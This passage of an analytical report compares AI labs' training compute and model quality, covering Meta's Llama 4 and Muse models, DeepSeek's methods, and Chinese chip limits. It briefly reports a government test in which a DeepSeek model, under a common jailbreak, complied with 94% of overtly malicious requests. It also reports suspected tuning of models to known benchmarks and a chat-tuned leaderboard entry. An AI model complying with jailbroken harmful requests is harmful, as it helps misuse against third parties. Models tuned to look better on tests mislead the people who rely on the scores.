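| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | more than 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Behemoth's figure assumes that Meta completed the run on 30 trillion tokens. Maverick's can be checked against the 2.38 million H100-hours Meta reported for its pretraining. If the figure is right, the chips ran at about 26% of their top speed. That is a little below the usual 30–50%, so Maverick's true figure may be slightly higher than the table shows.

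Maverick's training run was small by the standards of early 2025. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, used about 15 times as much training compute as Maverick, and Grok 3 used about 200 times as much. Maverick's weak score is therefore little evidence of what Meta could do with a large amount of compute.

Behemoth is more informative. On the central estimates, it used about 1.5 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only a ninth as much as Grok 3. Meta trained it on about 32,000 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about seven weeks. By the end of the year, Meta's lab was using 30 times that capacity. Its fleet must have been smaller in April, but a lack of chips for the final run probably didn't hold Llama 4 back.

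Scout and Maverick show that compute can be a poor guide to quality even within one model family. Scout used nearly twice as much compute as Maverick, but Maverick did better on every text test Meta reported for the finished models, including MMLU-Pro (80.5% against 74.3%). Maverick has almost four times as many parameters in which to store what it learns. Meta also distilled Behemoth into Maverick during training, so Maverick benefited from compute not counted in its own total.

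In Meta's own tests, Maverick also clearly outperformed the company's previous flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 73.4% on MMLU-Pro. The older model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, 24 times as many as Maverick. Meta's methods were improving, but its rivals had made more progress.

### What went wrong

Maverick's first public ranking made it look much stronger than it was. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two unnamed models' answers. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* reports that this put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed that Meta had disclosed that its entry was an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which was not the model people could download.

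By making a model's style more likeable, this kind of tuning could make up for a considerable difference in ability when people vote. The 56% preference that people showed for GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini is worth only about 42 points on a rating scale like LMArena's.

The released Maverick scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, 9 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14 below OpenAI's best model that month. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception as middling among users and in independent rankings. Part of the score gap arose because Maverick answered directly, while the leading labs were already releasing models that reasoned before answering.

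Meta said Behemoth beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 on some multilingual, reasoning and coding tests. In May 2025, however, TBPN Digest (2025) reported that Meta had delayed the model because of disappointing internal performance. The report is secondhand, but it is easier to believe because Meta never released Behemoth.

Two months later, Jeremie Ontiveros, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, offered a technical explanation. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025), Behemoth's design favoured large-scale pretraining, while progress at the frontier had shifted to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The parameter counts fit this account, since Behemoth needs about 17 times as many operations per token as Maverick. Reinforcement learning would therefore have required a lot of compute, as it probably did for GPT-4.5. But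 Ontiveros was judging from outside Meta, and a design better suited to reinforcement learning might still have produced a weak model.

Meta's data filtering is another possible cause. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta removed the half of its fine-tuning examples that were easiest to predict, and 95% of one data set for Behemoth. According to *The Llama 4 Herd*, Meta did this because too much fine-tuning can make a model explore less during reinforcement learning. Such severe filtering may also have removed useful examples, but that is speculation.

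Meta had also lost experienced people. TBPN Digest reported that 11 of the 14 researchers on the Llama team had left. Fourteen people are too few to have built Llama 4, so the number probably refers to the original Llama researchers. Some former members wrote on LinkedIn that they had worked on the first three generations but not the fourth. If so, Meta had lost much of its experience before Llama 4 ran into trouble.

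### What Meta bought in 2025

Meta first responded by buying 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). The price was nearly $15 billion, about 1.6 times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2025. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

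Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also recruited researchers from rival labs, including three from OpenAI's Zurich office. TBPN Digest relayed talk of first-year pay packages worth more than $100 million. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 implies a price of roughly $2 per H100-hour. At that price, $100 million would buy 50 million H100-hours, 21 times what Meta used to pretrain Maverick.

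Meta evidently believed that it was short of the right people, but it wasn't pursuing them at the expense of chips. According to Patel and colleagues, its advertising business had $100 billion in annual cash flow, so money was no constraint. At the same time, Meta was building Prometheus, a data centre in Ohio with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026.

According to Fortune (2026), Meta also set up a second unit alongside Wang's to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Many observers saw this as a hedge by Zuckerberg in case Wang's longer-term research took too long to help Meta's products.

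### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta kept the weights private, unlike Llama's. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It scored 52 on a version of the index on which Maverick scored 18, according to techandbusinessorg.vercel.app.

The Decoder quotes Artificial Analysis's view that Meta had closed the gap to the frontier in a single release, but also reports that Muse Spark was weak at agentic work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427 and GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. The scores work like chess ratings, so Muse Spark would win only about one in five comparisons with GPT-5.4.

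SemiAnalysis was harsher, noting that two Chinese open-weight models released around the same time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, beat Muse Spark on most benchmarks. Llama 3, by contrast, had led the open-weight field when it came out. But SemiAnalysis argued that a lab that had just replaced its whole team should be judged by its rate of improvement.

On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth model in the series in five months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that it scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only two Claude models. The highest-scoring version was available only to selected partners.

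Two days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced an easy test with harder ones and gave more weight to hidden questions, partly to prevent gaming. Meta's position can still be compared across this change, although scores can't be compared directly.

Meta was still strong in October, when it released Muse Wonder and a more powerful version, Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports scores of 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 56 for Muse Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) also places Meta's models level with Sonnet 5.5 and below Opus 5.5, but criticizes their pricing and weak support for businesses.

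Two weeks later Artificial Analysis revised the index again, and tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of it. GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored at most 50. It had led GPT-6 Astra by 3 points and now trailed it by at least 7, although neither model had changed.

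Meta may have tuned its models to the kinds of tests that were already well known. The revision also added difficult scientific work and coding tasks whose solutions a real project's maintainers would have to accept, so it may simply have exposed areas where Meta was weaker. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests, on working through long PDF documents, but that test makes up only 5% of the index.

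In November the standard Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 46. The leaders were much further ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, second to Claude Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

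Meta was more competitive on price. Its small Muse Ember model matched Claude Haiku 5.5's score of 36 and cost $0.14 per task, compared with Haiku's $0.41. However, it answered only 21% of factual questions correctly, compared with 35% for Haiku.

### New methods or more chips?

Muse Spark's 34-point lead over Maverick on the same index partly reflects a year of improvement in everyone's methods, so the distance to the best model is a fairer measure of what the new team achieved. On Epoch AI's index, Maverick was 14 points behind the leader in April 2025, and Muse Spark 1.1 was 8 points behind in early August 2026. Meta's score rose 21 points over that period, while the leader's rose 15. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, Meta had cut its lag from about twelve months to about seven.

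Meta claims in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that its new approach reaches Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute". By the 6ND estimate, that would be less than 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta credits changes to the model's architecture, optimisation and data selection.

The claimed saving is in pretraining compute. VentureBeat attributes it to "thought compression", but Meta's post uses that term for a penalty during reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason in fewer tokens. Meta measured the saving by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to them and calculating the compute needed to match Maverick. The saving for a full-sized model could be quite different.

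Meta's tenfold efficiency gain is also less remarkable because it started from a weak position. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the industry's methods were becoming roughly three times as efficient each year. If that pace continued, a year of shared progress would leave Meta with an additional improvement of about threefold. That is substantial, but much of it may have come from catching up with methods that other labs already used.

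Behemoth is the closest thing to a control in this comparison. Meta built it with 23 times Maverick's compute, the old team and largely the old methods, and the result wasn't good enough to release. More compute alone therefore probably wouldn't have fixed Llama's problems. The control is imperfect, since Behemoth was never independently tested and Meta may have shelved it partly because it would have been expensive to run.

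Meta hasn't disclosed Muse Spark's size or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much compute it used. If it used as much as Behemoth, with methods ten times as efficient, its effective compute would be 230 times Maverick's. On the logarithmic scale used for scaling laws, the better methods would account for about 42% of that increase and the extra operations for the rest. If Muse Spark used no more compute than Maverick, the methods would account for the whole increase. Neither calculation includes the gains from reasoning, which Maverick lacked.

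Talent is also hard to separate from compute in this case. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed, which OpenAI spent billions of dollars on chips to learn. With its pay packages, Meta probably bought some of the results of its competitors' research compute. It also bought new data and a new organisation, and no published figures show how much each contributed.

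It is harder to credit talent and method for Muse Wonder, because Meta plainly used more compute. *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that Meta trained the model at Prometheus and built it on "larger, stronger base models" than Muse Spark's. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. When the two models did equally well on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others, and Meta attributes this to the base models.

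This suggests that a larger pretraining run broadens a model's abilities in ways that post-training doesn't easily match. But the base models were stronger as well as larger, so better methods may have contributed. Meta also chose both sets of tasks. Muse Wonder Full's fall on the revised index doesn't contradict the result, because Meta was comparing it with an older Meta model, but the fall does suggest that rivals' models did better on the new tests.

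SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that most of Meta's additional computing capacity was going to Meta Superintelligence Labs, even as the company considered renting some out. Anthropic had only about 1.2 times as much compute as Meta at the end of 2025, a difference well within the margin of error, but its models stayed ahead of Meta's throughout 2026. Anthropic has since added compute, but it already led Meta by 17 points on Epoch AI's index at the start of 2026.

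## DeepSeek: strong models from a modest training budget

Meta ended 2025 with about a million H100-equivalents and no competitive model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example of the opposite, a lab that built strong models with comparatively little compute. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model with a stated training cost of less than $6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% as investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips. DeepSeek used much less compute than its American rivals, but it usually reached each level of capability well after them, and in the spring of 2026 its best model was about eight months behind.

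### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

By rough estimates, DeepSeek trained V3 with a twelfth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4o. V3's training compute was also less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, which xAI released two months after V3.

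DeepSeek pretrained on 2,048 H800s for about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It has the same top speed, but Nvidia slowed the links between chips so that the 2022 US export rules would still allow its sale.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
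| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is what it would cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of running the model for users. An internal version of R1 generated some of the post-training data, and the 5,000 hours listed for post-training are probably too few to include training that model.

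### How DeepSeek saved compute and memory

Most of the saving in operations came from the mixture-of-experts design. Nearly every layer of V3 has 256 small blocks called experts, plus one that processes every token. A router sends each token to the eight of the 256 that score highest for it, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Because each token skips the other 248, V3 needs about an eighteenth of the operations of a conventional model of the same size, though the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

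A mixture-of-experts model only works well if the experts share the load. When the router favours a few of them, the chips that hold those experts fall behind and the other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty during training to prevent this, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for idle ones. In a trial on a smaller model, this change raised the score on the coding test HumanEval from 40% to 46%, though the MMLU score fell by a point.

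Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model generates text. A Transformer refers back to earlier tokens through lists of numbers called keys and values, which it stores to avoid recalculating them. V3 has 128 attention heads with keys and values of 128 numbers each, so the standard method would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek compresses these into 512 numbers and adds 64 for the token's position, so it stores only 576, or 57 times fewer. Many rival models already used simpler methods to shrink this store, so V3's advantage over them was smaller. With more free memory, a chip can serve more users at once or produce more attempts during reinforcement learning.

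Training with 8-bit numbers, instead of the 16-bit numbers labs typically used, can double a chip's speed, though it doesn't reduce the number of operations. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can force the rest of its group to round to almost zero. DeepSeek limits this error by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. It also moves running totals to more precise storage after every 128 terms and keeps the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

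The last saving comes from overlapping communication with computation. V3's experts are on different machines, so tokens must be sent to their experts and back. On DeepSeek's cluster this took about as long as the calculations, and chips that did one and then the other would spend about half their time waiting. A schedule called DualPipe divides the work into small batches and feeds them in from both ends of the chain of chips. A chip can then calculate with one batch while the data for another is in transit.

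V3's pretraining still ran at an ordinary speed, averaging 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. That is about 34% of the chips' top 16-bit speed, within the typical range of 30–50%. The 8-bit numbers and DualPipe may therefore have done little more than offset the slow links and the heavy traffic between experts. They made a mixture-of-experts model practical on restricted chips, but the design itself cut the compute.

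DeepSeek compared V3's base model, the version before post-training, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from July 2024. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Meta's used roughly 11 times as much compute.

| Test | V3 base model | Llama 3.1 405B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 82.9 | 82.7 |
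| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 65.2 | 54.9 |

V3 only matched Llama at predicting text and recalling facts, but was far ahead in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains part of that lead. Even so, matching Llama's text prediction with an eleventh of the compute is a large gain in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimated a much lower efficiency for DeepSeek, probably because they counted V3's idle parameters, which would overstate the model's compute 18-fold.

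### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and writes out its reasoning first. A program then rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

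advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. Older methods often trained a second model, typically as large as the first, to predict the reward. Using the group average instead saves the compute and memory that model would need.

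A companion model, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and further training stages, partly to make the reasoning easier to read. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) describes R1's reasoning as on a par with that of OpenAI's o1, whose full version came out a month before R1.

The extra training appears to have taken little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training a version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20% more than V3's pretraining. DeepSeek also reused its most expensive run repeatedly. By mid-2025 it had released six models with V3's architecture, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

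### The dispute of January 2025

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes the cost of experiments and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about 900 times as much on research and training compute in 2024, but most of that money went on such work. Many people concluded from R1 that AI developers didn't need large amounts of compute, and they often compared V3's figure with the billions that American labs were spending.

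Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $40 million, it would have cost seven times as much as V3.

Amodei argued that this gap was normal, calling V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 trailed the best American models by about as much as if their training compute had been halved. A model of V3's quality should then cost about eight times less (4 × 2) than an American model from a year earlier, without any unusual breakthrough.

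Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, and his argument depends on his own guesses. The compute estimates suggest that DeepSeek did somewhat better than his trend. In the seven months between GPT-4o and V3, a fourfold annual decline and the same factor of two would predict a 4.5-fold reduction in compute, but V3 used about a twelfth of GPT-4o's compute. If those estimates are right, DeepSeek was 2.6 times as efficient as the trend predicted, which is equivalent to about eight months of progress. That is impressive but much smaller than the headlines implied, and other labs could adopt DeepSeek's methods because it published them.

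Amodei said V3 was close to American models 7–10 months older, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. According to *Anthropic CEO*, a reply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Claude model with that advantage was a newer version, released only two months before V3. DeepSeek may therefore not have been as far behind as Amodei suggested.

Amodei explained R1 differently. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every lab was spending little on it, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. Several companies could therefore match the leader for a while, but he expected this to end quickly as budgets grew. He was partly right. DeepSeek has not come as close to the frontier since, although many labs still make good reasoning models.

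The two sides also disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek had. Amodei cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and the less powerful H20s, and put their cost at about $1 billion. He warned that the estimate might be wrong. If it was right, V3's pretraining used only 4% of the chips. Spread over four years, the chips would cost $250 million a year, 45 times V3's stated training cost.

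Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American labs in compute. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest a wider gap. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had roughly eight times the capacity of DeepSeek's reported fleet, counting every chip in that fleet as an H100. The true ratio is probably higher, because the fleet includes H20s, which are much slower than H100s at training. DeepSeek was far better equipped than the $5.6 million figure suggests, but it still had much less compute than the leaders.

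### Tests by the US government

DeepSeek's own benchmark results make it look closer to the frontier than outside tests do. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

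V3.1 was also expensive to use for its quality. One of the American models performed similarly and cost 35% less on average, so cheap training had not made DeepSeek's models the cheapest to run. They were also easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap probably reflects DeepSeek's priorities more than its compute.

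The announcement was openly political and quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". The next evaluation is more useful because it gives detailed scores and explains the method. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks that it had chosen in advance. These are some of the results, in per cent except for the last row:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
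|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

In the overall rating, a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 12 times V4-Pro's odds. CAISI placed V4-Pro level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek published, it was level with models only two months old.

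V4-Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the two public tests in the table but fell far behind on the private and semi-private ones. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to familiar benchmarks, but the private tests may also demand skills where it is weaker. CAISI had reason to want an American lead, but it checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA score. It also found that V4-Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

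Epoch AI's index independently shows the same lag. V4-Pro matched GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 came out, and DeepSeek's previous flagship, V3.2, took just as long to match OpenAI's best score of April 2025.

### Compute from V3 to V4

DeepSeek's training runs grew slowly after V3. V4's parameter and token counts come from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and V3.2's compute figure comes from Epoch AI.

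| Model | Release | Parameters (total / active) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion / 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The compute for DeepSeek's largest training run tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. At the industry's usual rate of growth, it would have increased sevenfold. If Microsoft's claim about OpenAI's training run for GPT-5.6 Sol is right, that run used 16 to 55 times as much compute as V4-Pro's.

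Better methods made up for part of the difference. V4-Flash used about 40% less training compute than V3.2, but DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model did better on most internal tests. V4 also handles long texts much more efficiently. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs for each new token and 10% of the memory for keys and values. In post-training, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

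Amodei's fourfold annual decline would give a 2.5-fold saving over the eight months between GPT-5 and V4-Pro. The estimated saving was about sevenfold, so DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of nearly three, about as much as it did with V3. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is speculative, however, and benchmark tuning or distillation from stronger models could account for some of the advantage.

An efficiency advantage of this size is not enough to make up for the gap in chips. A lab with an eighth of the leader's compute that is 2.6 times as efficient has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If methods improve fourfold a year, the lab needs nearly ten months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader will have improved by then. DeepSeek's actual lag is close to ten months. The match is partly luck, since the inputs are so uncertain, but the calculation shows how a very efficient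 lab can keep pace for years without catching up.

DeepSeek's own report is a little more optimistic. It estimates that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

### V4.1 and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek says it outperforms V4-Pro because of new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside tests pointed to good value for money more than a clear lead in ability.

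DeepSeek's October update scored 45 on the Intelligence Index, second among large open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. That is roughly level with the standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder, at 44, and far behind GPT-6.2 Astra, at about 62, though the tests in the index change often. DeepSeek did much better in cybersecurity, ranking second overall on Artificial Analysis' index for that field in October, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). Six months earlier, hacking had been one of V4-Pro's weakest areas in CAISI's tests.

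The larger V4.1-Pro took longer. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relayed a September report by The Information that DeepSeek was training a 2-trillion-parameter model and planned to reach 8 trillion later. 凤凰网 guessed that the 2-trillion-parameter model was V4.1-Pro and would probably appear in the second half of October. On 8 November, its *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) described V4.1-Pro as still in limited testing.

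The evidence on that test is thin. A developer found that the model DeepSeek served as V4-Pro passed 32 of 50 private tasks, up from 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had been redirecting V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash since mid-September, so the developer may have been testing the smaller model.

Amodei had claimed that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American labs. But in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei has chips but no leading lab to prove what they can do. DeepSeek's behaviour fits this account. It charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours, which encourages customers to use its chips at quieter times, and it has concentrated on making its models cheaper to run. Its service also had two brief outages in a week in early November, which 凤凰网 partly attributed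 to heavy use.

DeepSeek's methods have been efficient for two years, while its largest training runs have grown less than half as fast as the industry's. A shortage of compute explains this better than a shortage of ideas. The evidence doesn't prove that a lack of chips caused DeepSeek's lag or the wait for V4.1-Pro, since a company with plenty of chips might also charge more at busy times, and new designs often take longer than planned.

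Huawei's Ascend chips now ease DeepSeek's chip shortage for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips handle a substantial part of V4.1-Flash's traffic. In a two-hour sample from DeepSeek, requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, and the typical wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds. The system had already stored most of that input from earlier requests, which made the work much easier. The published code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Serving users on Huawei's chips leaves more of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips free for research and training.

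Training on Ascend is harder, and Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with it in June 2026, according to Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026). That month a team led by Huawei, not DeepSeek, said it had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This is a real advance, but the cluster had half as many chips as the one DeepSeek used for V3, and pretraining usually takes much more compute than post-training.

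DeepSeek intends to move its training to Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, according to the report 凤凰网 relayed. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. As of September 2026, however, no Chinese lab had advertised training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters on domestic chips.

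## Moonshot, Alibaba and the effect of chip controls

Moonshot AI and Alibaba both came closer to the frontier in 2026 than DeepSeek did, under the same US controls on advanced chips. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. By August, both had models that outscored the best from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on Epoch AI's index.

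The chip controls are a rough test of the claim that labs need large amounts of compute to stay at the frontier, because they limit access to chips in a country with many skilled engineers and a large home market. If the claim is right, Chinese labs should trail the leaders for as long as the controls work.

The chip controls are far from a clean test of whether compute access determines which labs stay at the frontier, because they don't block all access and they change over time. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to license some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. The bureau previously refused such applications by default, but now reviews them case by case.

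Chinese labs also have less money. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Many Chinese researchers also move to American labs, partly because those labs have more compute, according to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by the writer Dan Wang.

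### How large the compute gap is

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much power the servers can draw. They then inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing for a four-month delay between sale and installation.

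The site has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, so together the chips are equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site.

Abundant electricity doesn't close this gap, because Huawei's chips use more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's current power at 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

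Looking at a single site could be misleading if China spread its chips over many smaller ones, but Huawei hasn't made enough chips for that to matter much. It had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they have about as much computing power as 690,000 H100s, which is less than two-thirds of Colossus 2's.

Estimates of China's total disadvantage range from less than 4-fold to more than 100-fold, mainly because they count different things:

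- **Production.** Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a larger estimate, which Feith cites in a piece for the Hudson Institute. It implies that the United States will produce between 43 and 111 times as much as Huawei in 2026.
- **Chips that each country obtains.** The Institute for Progress also calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below four.
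- **Total capacity.** Wang says that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that remote access to foreign clouds gives China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so renting may have roughly doubled their supply.

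Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, which would offset much of Huawei's progress. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

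A sevenfold gap in compute would put Chinese labs roughly nine months behind the leader if their methods were equally good. Training compute at the frontier grows about 4.4-fold a year and methods become about three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 0.76 years (ln 7 / ln 13).

### How far behind the models are

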